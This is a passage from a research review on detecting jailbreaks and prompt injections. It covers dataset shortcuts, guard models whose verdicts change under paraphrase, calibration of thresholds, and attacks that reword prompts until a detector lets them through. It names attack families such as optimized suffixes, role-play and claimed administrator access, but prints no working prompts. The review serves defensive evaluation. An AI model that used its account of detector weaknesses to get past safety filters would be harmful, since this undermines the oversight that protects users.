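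Performance on a new dataset is also hard to predict. When each dataset was held out of training, the detector caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, the detector built on Llama caught 99% of attacks, while the one built on the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 2B, caught none.

The ROC-AUC of 0.912 may be too low or too high. Most of the datasets contain only one class and so have no ROC-AUC of their own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 rounds. Each round has its own detector, and scores may not be comparable across rounds. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Part of the fall in ROC-AUC may therefore come from mixing scales rather than from worse ranking within a dataset. But 10.5% of the samples, all benign, have exact duplicates in another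 dataset. When Fomin held out one benign dataset, some of its prompts were still in the training data, which made the test easier.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out what the detectors had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, such as role-play. Fomin trained a logistic regression on these features and compared the weight of each feature with its weight after one dataset was removed from training. For feature j, the retention is

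rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

where wⱼ is the weight with all datasets and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the weight without dataset i. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0, which stays near 1.9 when most of the datasets are removed but falls to 0.06 without Jayavibhav. Its retention is 0.06 / 2.0 = 0.03, so nearly all of its weight depended on that one dataset. A negative retention means that the feature switched from counting as evidence of an attack to counting against it, or the reverse.

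Fomin classed features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma 3 27B, a larger model from Google. The cutoff is arbitrary, and the share on Llama would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with one of 0.7.

Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts are about as common in benign prompts as in attacks. The other six are at least 1.5 times as common in attacks, so a researcher who compared only their frequency in the two classes would take them for good signs of an attack.

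Retention can be low either because a feature reflects a quirk of one dataset or because it detects a kind of attack that only that dataset contains. A feature that detects password extraction in general could lose most of its weight when Mosscap is left out, only because the remaining data have few examples. Fomin would classify this feature as a shortcut, although it might work well on new attempts to steal a password.

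Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time with the autoencoder's features and 89.1% with raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Attack detectors could therefore easily use the identity of the dataset, but this doesn't prove that they do. Office e-mails and password games, for example, differ in subject and purpose, so any good representation of their meaning would tell them apart.

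Removing the 14 shortcuts changed the average ROC-AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap. He suggests that other features make up for their absence. Such redundancy can also make a family of features look unimportant in an ablation.

### Seven fixes that failed

Fomin then tried seven ways to make the detectors rely less on the source of a prompt. The table shows the change in performance on held-out datasets.

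| Fix | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Train the representation so that a second classifier can't name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight each prompt by the inverse of its dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight each prompt by the inverse square root of its dataset's size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
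| Give attacks and benign prompts equal weight | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

These changes appear to be in accuracy, but Fomin compares them with a gap of 8.4 points of ROC-AUC, which is a different scale. Still, accuracy on held-out datasets was about 82%, and none of the fixes raised it by as much as one point. Fomin tuned the fixes reasonably but not exhaustively. The first fix was also unstable, raising accuracy on one dataset by 13 points and lowering it on another by 9.

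The second fix is the most informative because it did harm. Removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset lowered the score by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions lowered it by only 0.02, so the dataset directions must also help to recognize attacks. The effect varied greatly between datasets. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail, a set of injections in e-mails, and fell by 34 points on InjecAgent.

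### From activations to text

Fomin's detectors use a model's internal activations, which most detectors in this report do not, so the result can only be inferred for detectors based on word counts, embeddings and style measures. Activations are computed from the text, so any clue they contain about the dataset must already be in the prompt. Some of these clues, such as the fixed instructions in Mosscap, are even easier to find by counting words. Fomin also found that text embeddings of prompts were more alike within a dataset than across datasets, with an average similarity of 0.635 against 0.545. This evidence does not show how far a text detector's ROC-AUC would fall, because a simple detector may be unable to use a clue that the activations make available.

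Some direct evidence comes from text detectors, mostly about false alarms. Shire and Kim trained a TF-IDF model and two fine-tuned encoders, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, to detect prompt injections. The best had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out prompts from the training sources but flagged about a third of 872 benign prompts from outside sources. No threshold allowed any detector to reach an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the outside prompts. Even at the most favorable thresholds, the three detectors flagged between 23% and 28% of them.

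Shire and Kim chose outside prompts about security and related topics, so the prompts were difficult as well as unfamiliar. The effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity are hard to separate, but a further experiment suggests that the source of the prompts matters. Training on additional harmless prompts that resemble attacks almost eliminated false alarms on similar prompts written for the benchmark, but many false alarms remained on the outside prompts.

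How Shire and Kim made their dataset may have contributed. GPT-4o-mini rewrote every benign training prompt, while about half of the attacks in the whole dataset came directly from public collections. The model's writing style was therefore more common in benign prompts than in attacks, and a detector could have learned to treat that style as a weak sign of a harmless prompt. A test with benign prompts in their original wording would show whether it did.

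*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* trained embedding detectors on one of four datasets and tested them on another. On average, a trained classifier wrongly flagged 47% of harmless prompts and missed 17% of attacks, while the paper's own method wrongly flagged 33% and missed 26%. Either detector would block too many harmless prompts to work as an automatic filter.

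Even a detector that needs no labeled attacks can fail on new data, because its threshold has to be chosen using existing data. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of a windowed perplexity filter to flag 5% of the instructions in Dolly, which a company's employees wrote for the dataset. At that threshold, the filter flagged between 12% and 17% of benign prompts from real users in ToxicChat, depending on which language model computed the perplexity.

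### A near-perfect score explained by length

Things other than a prompt's source can also reveal its label. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tried to predict whether an attack spread over several turns of conversation would succeed. Their 7,525 conversations all came from one automated attack method aimed at four language models, and about 70% of the attacks succeeded. The dataset included no benign conversations.

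The researchers turned each message into a vector, in one version with TF-IDF and in another with a dense embedding model. A conversation then becomes a path through the vector space, with measurable properties such as its total length:

L = Σᵢ ‖vᵢ₊₁ − vᵢ‖

where vᵢ is the vector of message i. Classifiers that used these properties reached a ROC-AUC of 0.991 with either kind of vector.

Most of this came from the number of turns. Failed attacks always ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 on average. Removing the number of turns from the features didn't lower the score, because path length contains nearly the same information. If every step has length 1, an eight-turn conversation (16 messages) has a path of length 15, and a three-turn conversation has a path of length 5.

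Ozmen and Majumdar therefore kept only the first six turns of the 2,926 conversations that lasted that long. The ROC-AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They estimate how much of the original result was due to length with a standard measure of separation between two normal distributions:

d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(ROC-AUC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A ROC-AUC of 0.991 gives a d′ of 3.35, and a ROC-AUC of 0.70 gives a d′ of 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared d′ values add up, so shape accounts for 0.74² / 3.35², or about 5%, and length for the other 95%. This estimate is rough because the two ROC-AUC figures come from different sets of conversations.

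Some of the remaining performance may also come from the outcome itself, because the data for an attack that succeeded on the sixth turn include the successful answer. Without the sixth turn, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.67. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61, still better than guessing.

TF-IDF did slightly better than the dense embeddings once length was equal (0.70 against 0.67 with logistic regression), but the difference was not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Ozmen and Majumdar conclude that the choice between them has no meaningful effect. Their finding is about predicting an attack's success from the shape of a conversation, so it isn't evidence that TF-IDF and embeddings are equally good at telling a jailbreak prompt from a harmless one.

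### Withholding one type of jailbreak

Operators also need to know whether a detector can catch a strategy that didn't exist when it was trained. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) first compared detectors on familiar types of jailbreak, then withheld one type at a time from training. They added 78 jailbreaks from an earlier study to Shen and colleagues' collection. To vary the wording, they translated prompts into Spanish and back, then replaced some words with synonyms.

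The first comparison used 30 random splits. The table gives the averages.

| Features | Classifier | ROC-AUC | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Logistic regression | 0.954 | 15.1% |
| TF-IDF | Extra Trees | 0.986 | 4.2% |
| TF-IDF | LightGBM | 0.987 | 6.6% |
| Word sequence | LSTM, an older type of neural network | 0.854 | 12.0% |
| BERT vectors | Logistic regression | 0.912 | 18.9% |
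| BERT vectors | Extra Trees | 0.904 | 26.7% |
| BERT vectors | LightGBM | 0.906 | 21.5% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Fine-tuned BERT | 0.997 | 1.7% |

The miss rate for the LSTM is uncertain, since the paper also gives a detection rate of 93.3%, which would mean 6.7% missed.

Fine-tuned BERT was the best detector by a clear margin, but every detector that used BERT only to produce vectors for a separate classifier did worse than the weakest TF-IDF detector. The edited copies of templates in Shen and colleagues' collection probably explain much of this gap. A random split puts copies in both the training and test sets, and word counts are very good at recognizing them. The translated and reworded variants could have made this worse, because Hawkins and colleagues don't say whether they kept all variants of a prompt in the same set.

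For the second experiment, they needed to know the type of each jailbreak. They had hand-labeled examples of each type, including 112 of character role-play but only 10 of appeals to ethics. They trained BERT classifiers on these examples to label the remaining jailbreaks, with an accuracy above 80%. They then trained the detector without any prompts of one type and tested it on that type.

| Type withheld from training | Jailbreaks missed |
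|---|---|
| Character role-play | 4% |
| Claiming to be a superior model | 0% |
| "Sudo mode" (claimed administrator access) | 0% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 4% |
| Appeals to ethics | 8% |

The detector had its highest miss rate on appeals to ethics, which the researchers consider the type least like the others. They take this as a sign that the detector will miss more distinctive strategies more often. That is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from one type with very few hand-labeled examples. Three of the other types belong to a single broader group, so withholding one of them still left similar prompts in training.

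The experiment probably makes new strategies look easier to detect than they are. Some prompts of the withheld type may have remained in the training data, because jailbreak prompts often combine several strategies and the machine labels were little more than 80% accurate. More importantly, the jailbreaks in the test came from the same forums and websites, in the same year, as those in training. The detector could therefore still use anything else that separated them from the benign prompts, such as a forum's slang or a character's name.

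In Fomin's data, accuracy on the two jailbreak datasets was 70.8% when each was held out separately and 69.8% when both were held out together. Some jailbreaks remained in training even then, because Jayavibhav and Qualifire also contain them. For the plain harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, the same change lowered accuracy from 71% to 45%, because the two datasets are similar enough that training on one had helped the detector with the other.

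Hawkins and colleagues also extracted keywords with KeyBERT, a tool that picks out the words whose embeddings are closest to that of the whole text. "ChatGPT" was a common keyword in both jailbreaks and other prompts, but "OpenAI", "ethics", "guidelines", "morality" and "DAN" were more typical of jailbreaks. The researchers suggest that jailbreak prompts often discuss the policy of the company behind the model because they ask the model to ignore it. They propose a feature that measures how much a prompt refers to the model's developer and its rules.

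A feature that measures talk of the developer's rules might generalize better than single words. Counting "OpenAI" would not help detect a jailbreak that targets another company's model, but the broader feature could still pick up talk of that company's rules. The researchers did not test such a feature. It would probably raise false alarms on harmless questions about AI policy and miss a role-play story that never mentions rules. The keywords also describe the prompts and do not show what the fine-tuned BERT model relied on.

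### Fluent attacks and unreadable suffixes

A harder test leaves all jailbreaks out of training. Tehabsim and colleagues trained a logistic regression on four language models' activations for ordinary prompts and plain harmful requests, then tested it on twelve families of jailbreaks. Its average ROC-AUC was between 0.88 and 0.95, depending on the model, but it caught only 40% to 71% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of about 5%, and 19% to 42% at about 1%.

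One family, SAA, adds an optimized suffix to a harmful request. At the 5% setting, the detector caught almost none of these attacks on three of the four models. The perplexity filter caught all of them on three models and a quarter on the fourth. However, the filter's average detection rate over all twelve families was at most 25%, because most of the other families use fluent prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues suggest using perplexity to complement other detectors, and this result supports that, since the filter did best where the other detector failed.

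Silverstein, Golub and colleagues compared text detectors on fluent attacks and attacks with suffixes in *SusFactor*. SusFactor is a neural classifier from 0DIN, a company that pays security researchers for new attacks on language models. Its 68,935 training prompts include 3,426 attacks bought this way. The test used 338 successful attacks from JailbreakBench and 100 benign prompts. The fluent attacks come from PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite a request. The others come from GCG and DSN, related methods that add an unreadable suffix.

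The paper gives Prompt Guard 2's miss rate on PAIR and SusFactor's miss rates without the 0DIN attacks. A post by 0DIN gives the other rates by attack type, except Prompt Guard 2's rate on GCG, which can be calculated from the totals.

| Attack | Prompt Guard 2 | SusFactor | SusFactor trained without 0DIN's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (fluent) | 79.7% missed | 11.6% missed | 31.9% missed |
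| GCG (suffix) | about 26% missed | 12.5% missed | 86.3% missed |
| DSN (suffix, two sets) | 2.1% missed | 12.6% and 11.7% missed | 95.8% and 85.1% missed |

Prompt Guard 2 missed four out of five fluent attacks but hardly any DSN attacks. SusFactor's miss rates were nearly equal, which 0DIN interprets as a sign that it detects adversarial intent rather than surface technique. The last column makes this doubtful. When trained without the 0DIN attacks, SusFactor missed most attacks with suffixes, although these contain the harmful request in plain words. It should have caught many of them if it had learned to recognize intent in general.

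A simpler explanation is that SusFactor detects the kinds of attack it was trained on. When the 0DIN attacks are left out of training, its malicious examples come almost entirely from WildJailbreak, whose prompts are mostly fluent. The 0DIN collection includes attacks with suffixes like those of GCG. Such attacks can be as hard to detect for a detector trained on prose as fluent attacks are for one trained on unusual strings.

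Silverstein and colleagues argue that the experiment shows the value of real attacks from security researchers. Those 3,426 prompts did matter, but a few thousand GCG suffixes, which anyone can generate with public code, might have closed the same gap. The team didn't test this and trained each version only once. Part of the increase in missed attacks comes from the threshold, because the version without the 0DIN attacks flagged only 1% of benign prompts, compared with 9% for the full version. The threshold can't explain the whole increase, because the ROC-AUC also fell, from 0.954 to 0.733 overall and to 0.544 on one of the DSN sets, where the detector separated attacks from benign prompts little better than chance.

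## Whether a detector's verdict survives a paraphrase

In a paraphrase test, researchers reword a text without changing its meaning and check whether the detector gives the same verdict. This changes less than testing on a new dataset, where the subjects, strategies and authors all change at once and a lower score can therefore have several causes. They have run paraphrase tests on chatbot answers, benign prompts and requests for harmful images, but hardly ever on jailbreak prompts.

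### Blind and adaptive rewording

Here, a paraphrase is a rewording made without access to the detector, as when a user retells a familiar jailbreak template in their own words. In adaptive rewording, the attacker uses the detector's verdicts to guide the changes.

A detector that misses few paraphrases still gives only weak protection against an attacker who keeps rewording. If it misses 5% of an attack's paraphrases, and the misses are independent, an attacker who can see the verdicts needs to try about 20 versions on average to find one that passes.

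When a paraphrase changes a detector's verdict, the direction of the change matters. The detector misses an attack if it flagged the original jailbreak but allows the paraphrase, and it raises a false alarm if it allowed a harmless prompt but flags the paraphrase. Some changes correct an earlier mistake. A count of changed verdicts doesn't separate these cases.

| | Paraphrase flagged | Paraphrase passed |
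|---|---|---|
| Original flagged | 70 | 15 |
| Original passed | 10 | 5 |

Recall falls only from 85% to 80%, although 25 verdicts changed.

Some studies make several paraphrases of each text and report the label flip rate, the share of texts for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict. This share grows with the number of paraphrases. If each of m paraphrases changes the verdict with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one change is

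1 − (1 − q)^m

If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of changing the detector's verdict, the chance that at least one of ten paraphrases changes it is about 40%. A detector can therefore have a 40% flip rate over ten paraphrases and still be quite stable on any single one.

### Six guard models and reworded answers

The most detailed measurement comes from Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*. They tested guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a text is safe, in two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. They reworded a chatbot's answers, not the prompts, so their results don't directly measure jailbreak detection. The experiment had four steps:

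1. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small open language model, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset for research on hate speech.
2. The same model reworded each answer, with the instruction to keep its meaning and tone.
3. The same model then judged whether each rewording still meant the same, and the researchers discarded those that failed.
4. Each guard model gave every version a score between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the threshold.

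The researchers grouped the answers by the original version's score. They called scores up to 0.25 confidently unsafe, scores of at least 0.75 confidently safe, and the rest ambiguous. The table shows the label flip rate in each group, with the first two columns rounded to whole percentages.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
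| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

Flips are unsurprising in the ambiguous group, where a small change in score can cross the threshold. In the other two groups, between 36% and 75% of the answers first classified as confidently unsafe had a paraphrase that the guard model classified as safe, but under 1% of those first classified as confidently safe had one that it classified as unsafe.

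However, the unsafe groups were probably tiny. Pinneri and Louizos don't give the group sizes, but their percentages match simple fractions, which percentages from large groups seldom do. For example, 35.71% is 5 out of 14, 53.12% is 17 out of 32, and 75% could be 3 out of 4, though multiples such as 10 out of 28 would fit too. After a later training experiment, ShieldGemma's two rates in this group became 3.03% and 5.26%, which are also simple fractions (1 out of 33 and 1 out of 19).

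If 5 out of 14 is right, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 13% to 65%, so the differences between guard models in this column mean little. The safe groups must be much larger, because a flip rate of 0.06% is possible only in a group of at least about 1,500 answers. The number of flips may therefore be similar in both groups, or even higher in the safe one. In a safe group of 2,000, Granite Guardian 2B's rate of 0.77% would mean about 15 flips.

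### Did the paraphrases keep their meaning?

A changed verdict is an error only if the two texts mean the same thing. Pinneri and Louizos checked their judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. When pairs rated 4 or higher counted as equivalent, 64% of the pairs the judge accepted were equivalent. Precision rose above 90% only with a looser standard for equivalence or a very strict cutoff on the judge's confidence. At a cutoff of 0.98, precision was 92%, but the judge found only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs.

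The judge's precision may have been higher in the actual experiment than on the rated pairs. Only about a quarter of the rated pairs were equivalent, and precision rises with the share of true paraphrases. That share should be larger among rewordings that a model wrote to keep the meaning.

Still, some paraphrases that clearly changed the meaning got through. In one example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence still allows authorized access, so a guard model could reasonably score it differently. A chatbot may also soften a hateful answer when rephrasing it. The change from unsafe to safe would then be partly correct, which could explain some of the high flip rates in the unsafe groups.

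Two smaller sets of paraphrases avoid this problem because people wrote and checked them. One contains different ways of declining to answer, and the other different ways of agreeing with the user. Llama Guard 3 8B gave every wording of the refusal an average safety score of at least 0.95 across the prompts. But on at least one prompt, most wordings scored more than 0.9 away from the original refusal. Even careful paraphrases can therefore change the score greatly, though the high averages suggest that this is rare.

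### Training a guard model to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. The method needs no human labels. It computes one target score p̂ for a set of n paraphrases and minimizes the average distance from it:

L = (1/n) × Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|

where pᵢ is the safety score of paraphrase i. The choice of target matters because the loss rewards agreement whether or not the shared verdict is correct. With the mean score as the target, flips became rare, but accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate benchmark with human safety labels, fell by about one percent. The training had pushed scores upward, in some models so far that no answers remained in the confidently unsafe group. A guard model that calls everything safe has a flip rate of zero.

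The researchers' own target depends on how the scores are spread:

1. Convert each score into log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0 and 1.
2. Measure the skew with (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ are the quartiles of z.
3. If a few scores are unusually high, use a low target, such as the 25th percentile. If a few are unusually low, use a high one, such as the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetric, use a value slightly below the middle, such as the 40th percentile.

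For example, five paraphrases might score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.37 and a median of 0.15. The skew of 0.79 is strongly positive, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.12. Training then lowers the two high scores toward those of the unsafe majority.

If a guard model wrongly calls most versions of a harmful answer safe, training with this rule raises the scores of the few versions it correctly called unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos call the target conservative, but this is true only when the high scores are the outliers.

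Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by 1.6 percentage points on average, with a slight drop for Granite Guardian 2B. The average flip rate fell from 36% to 15%, but this average weights the three confidence groups equally even though the unsafe group is tiny. Answers can also move between groups when the scores change.

The researchers tested temperature scaling, which divides a score's log-odds by a constant T. This changes the model's confidence but never moves a score across 0.5, so every verdict stays the same. With T = 5, a score of 0.02 becomes 0.31, so a confidently unsafe answer becomes ambiguous. For ShieldGemma 9B, scaling still lowered the flip rate from 39% to 0% in the unsafe group and from 50% to 3% in the ambiguous group.

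Splitting the answers at the threshold avoids this problem. The table shows flip rates before and after consistency training, separately for answers whose original version the guard model judged unsafe (below 0.5) and those it judged safe.

| Guard model | First judged unsafe | First judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
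| Granite Guardian 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% |

Unsafe verdicts became more stable in all six models, but safe verdicts became less stable in five of them. Because safe verdicts are much more common, the total number of flips may have risen. If Llama Guard 3 1B judges 2% of answers unsafe, for example, the share of all answers with a flip would rise from about 2.9% to 3.6%. This tradeoff could still be worthwhile if missing harm is worse than raising a false alarm, but the average flip rate doesn't show it.

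### Pirates, lawyers and Shakespeare

To check that the guard models hadn't just learned Qwen's usual way of rephrasing, Pinneri and Louizos tested them on answers rewritten in styles absent from training: Shakespearean English, legal language, an overly dramatic style and pirate talk. The table again shows flip rates before and after training, rounded to whole percentages.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
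|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58% → 37% | 84% → 75% | 6% → 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 85% → 27% | 91% → 82% | 13% → 17% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 20% → 17% | 69% → 72% | 19% → 27% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27% → 17% | 88% → 78% | 49% → 30% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42% → 18% | 84% → 56% | 10% → 4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 55% → 25% | 91% → 56% | 12% → 10% |

The "before" figures in the last column may be the most important in the study. Confidently safe verdicts almost never flipped under ordinary paraphrases, but they flipped for between 6% and 49% of answers under unusual styles, so the reassuring result for safe texts depends on mild rewording. If guard models treat prompts the same way, a user who writes oddly for fun could get many more false alarms than one who writes plainly.

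Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the benefits of training carry over to new styles. This holds for confidently unsafe answers in all six models, though these groups are again small. On confidently safe answers, verdicts flipped more often after training in both Llama Guards and in Granite Guardian 8B, and Granite Guardian 8B also got worse on ambiguous answers. Only the two ShieldGemmas and the smaller Granite Guardian improved in every group.

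### False alarms on paraphrased prompts

*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi's paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4 on prompts instead of answers. It used paraphrases of 150 benign prompts that look risky, taken from the XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard datasets. At their default thresholds, the five classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases.

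These false-alarm rates don't measure how often rewording a prompt changes the verdict. A classifier that rejects a harmless question in every wording has a high false-alarm rate, but its verdict never changes. The prompts are also hard negatives, meaning harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so the rates for ordinary traffic should be lower. Still, the range is wide enough to show that an operator can't tell from a default threshold how many harmless rewordings the classifier will block.

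Punjabi proposes replacing the fixed threshold with one based on ranks. Suppose that n benign texts have scores s₁ to sₙ, with higher scores meaning more suspicious, and that a new prompt has score s. Its p-value is

p = (1 + number of benign texts with sᵢ ≥ s) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the prompt if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate that the operator will accept. With 19 benign paraphrases and α = 5%, it flags the prompt only if the prompt scores higher than all 19. If the prompt is benign and nothing sets it apart from the paraphrases, each of the 20 texts is equally likely to have the top score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20. This reasoning depends only on the order of the scores, so it applies to any classifier, even one that outputs only a score.

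The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the scores is equally likely. The new prompt must look like one more text from the process that produced the others, although the texts don't have to be independent and can all be about the same thing. If a language model writes tidy paraphrases and the user's original is full of typing errors, a detector that scores typing errors as suspicious will rank the original first more than 1 time in 20. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies the same kind of calibration to other classifiers, adds that a lasting change in the incoming texts calls for weighted, stratified or adaptive versions of the method. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over benign prompts, so one group of users can have far more false alarms than another.

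Punjabi's own data raise doubt about the exchangeability assumption. If scores are exchangeable and have no ties, the p-values should be spread evenly over their possible values, but for all five classifiers they were not. The largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative shares ranged from 0.13 to 0.28, depending on the classifier. Tied scores could cause this, since some classifiers give almost every prompt a score near 0 or 1. If ties are not the cause, the originals and their paraphrases were not exchangeable, and the guarantee would not strictly apply to them.

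Calibration reduced false alarms on benign prompts to between 11% and 23%, but it also cut detection on JailbreakBench from between 36% and 100% to between 10% and 42%. Four of the five classifiers ended up detecting 10–14% of attacks, no higher than the false-alarm rates on the benign prompts, so they were hardly separating attacks from risky-looking harmless prompts. Their high detection rates before calibration must have come at least partly from flagging a large share of all prompts.

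Llama Guard 4 kept a detection rate of 42%, and Punjabi found a similar pattern for Llama Guard 3 and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. The audit interprets this as a sign that these classifiers have learned to ignore differences in wording. That interpretation is doubtful, at least if the comparison texts are paraphrases of the incoming prompt. A faithful paraphrase of a jailbreak is also a jailbreak, so a classifier that ignores wording would score the original and its paraphrases alike, and we would not expect the original to rank first. A high detection rate would then need another explanation, such as calibration paraphrases that no longer contained the attack.

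### Consistency of the target model's refusals

Target models can also change their verdicts when a prompt is reworded. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a corpus called ParaGuard to measure this with harmless prompts. They took 2,000 prompts from three collections and had five paraphrases written for each. They kept a version only if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the original, its characters overlapped by no more than 90%, and its score from three safety classifiers was between 0.30 and 0.70. The last rule removes both prompts that look dangerous and those that look entirely innocent, so the corpus contains mostly borderline cases.

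Mistral 7B refused 499 of the roughly 10,700 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, or about 4.7% each. But the researchers report a "confusion rate" of 40.88% for Mistral and 0.40% for Qwen. They conclude that Mistral's refusals are much less consistent than you would expect from its refusal rate.

The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an average score of at least 0.75 when compared with the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. The score is computed from differences in token embeddings, token probabilities and perplexity. These five neighbors can come from anywhere in the corpus and need not be paraphrases of the refused prompt, so the confusion rate does not measure how often paraphrasing flips a verdict. The scoring is also odd, because larger differences between a refused prompt and its neighbors count as more confusion, even though they make it less surprising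 that the model treated the prompts differently.

The hundredfold gap between the two models mostly reflects the choice of cutoff. Mistral's average score was 0.737 (standard deviation 0.038), and Qwen's was about 9% lower, at 0.670 (standard deviation 0.034). If the scores are normally distributed, these figures alone would put about 37% of Mistral's refusals and 1% of Qwen's above the 0.75 cutoff.

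ParaGuard itself is more useful than the confusion rate. It groups paraphrases by their original prompt, so anyone could count how often a model or detector accepts some versions of a prompt and rejects others. That would give a flip rate for false alarms on prompts, which neither the audit's rejection rates nor the flip rates for answers provide.

### When the rewording responds to the detector

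Adaptive tests are harder for detectors to pass. In *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026) ran one on HyPE, their detector for text-to-image systems. They trained HyPE only on benign prompts. It places each prompt in a curved embedding space and flags any that fall beyond a fixed distance from the center. The test prompts are plain requests for harmful images, mostly sexual or violent, and are not jailbreaks in the sense of T(P).

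A paraphrasing model reworded the harmful prompts separately for each detector, guided by that detector's output. The table shows F1 on ViSU, a dataset of paired harmful and benign prompts, before rewording and at two rewording strengths.

| Detector | Original prompts | Weaker rewording | Stronger rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPE | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| NSFW-Classifier | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
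| Latent Guard | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Detoxify | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| DiffGuard | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

HyPE remained the best detector, as Maljkovic and colleagues emphasize, but the share of harmful prompts it missed rose from 2% to 33% and then to 42%. Its precision hardly changed, which implies a steady false-alarm rate of about 2%, so an operator who watched only false alarms would not have noticed the decline. Three of the four other detectors caught no harmful prompts, though they had been weak even on the original ones.

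Results vary more on two sets that contain only harmful prompts. On NSFW56k, the rewording got past HyPE in 27% of cases at the weaker setting and 32% at the stronger. On a selection from I2P, it did so in 51% and 65%. HyPE had already missed 34% of the I2P prompts in their original wording, compared with 1% on NSFW56k, so part of the gap between the sets existed before the attack. Every other detector did worse on both sets, with attack success rates of at least 72%.

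These figures count a reworded prompt as an attack even if it no longer asks for the same thing. Maljkovic and colleagues show why this matters with a second test, in which the attacker had full access to HyPE's internals. At the strongest setting, HyPE's recall fell to 12%, but the altered prompts were hard to read and the images they produced were much less harmful. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between evading the detector and keeping the harmful intent. Their evidence is a set of example prompts and images, so it is hard to say how many of the prompts that evaded HyPE at milder settings had also lost their harmful intent.

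In general, adaptive evaluations have found many published defenses to be weaker than static tests suggested.

### The same jailbreaks before and after

Few published studies compare a detector's recall on the same jailbreak prompts before and after rewording, and none appear to do so for paraphrases written without access to the detector. The closest evidence comes from *GuardrailAgent*, in which Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) report an adaptive test of their own defense. GuardrailAgent compares each prompt with stored jailbreaks by similarity, then checks the remaining prompts against summaries of known attack strategies. Of 1,440 jailbreak prompts, 6.9% got past this input check in their original form and 3.3% got past it after adaptive rewording.

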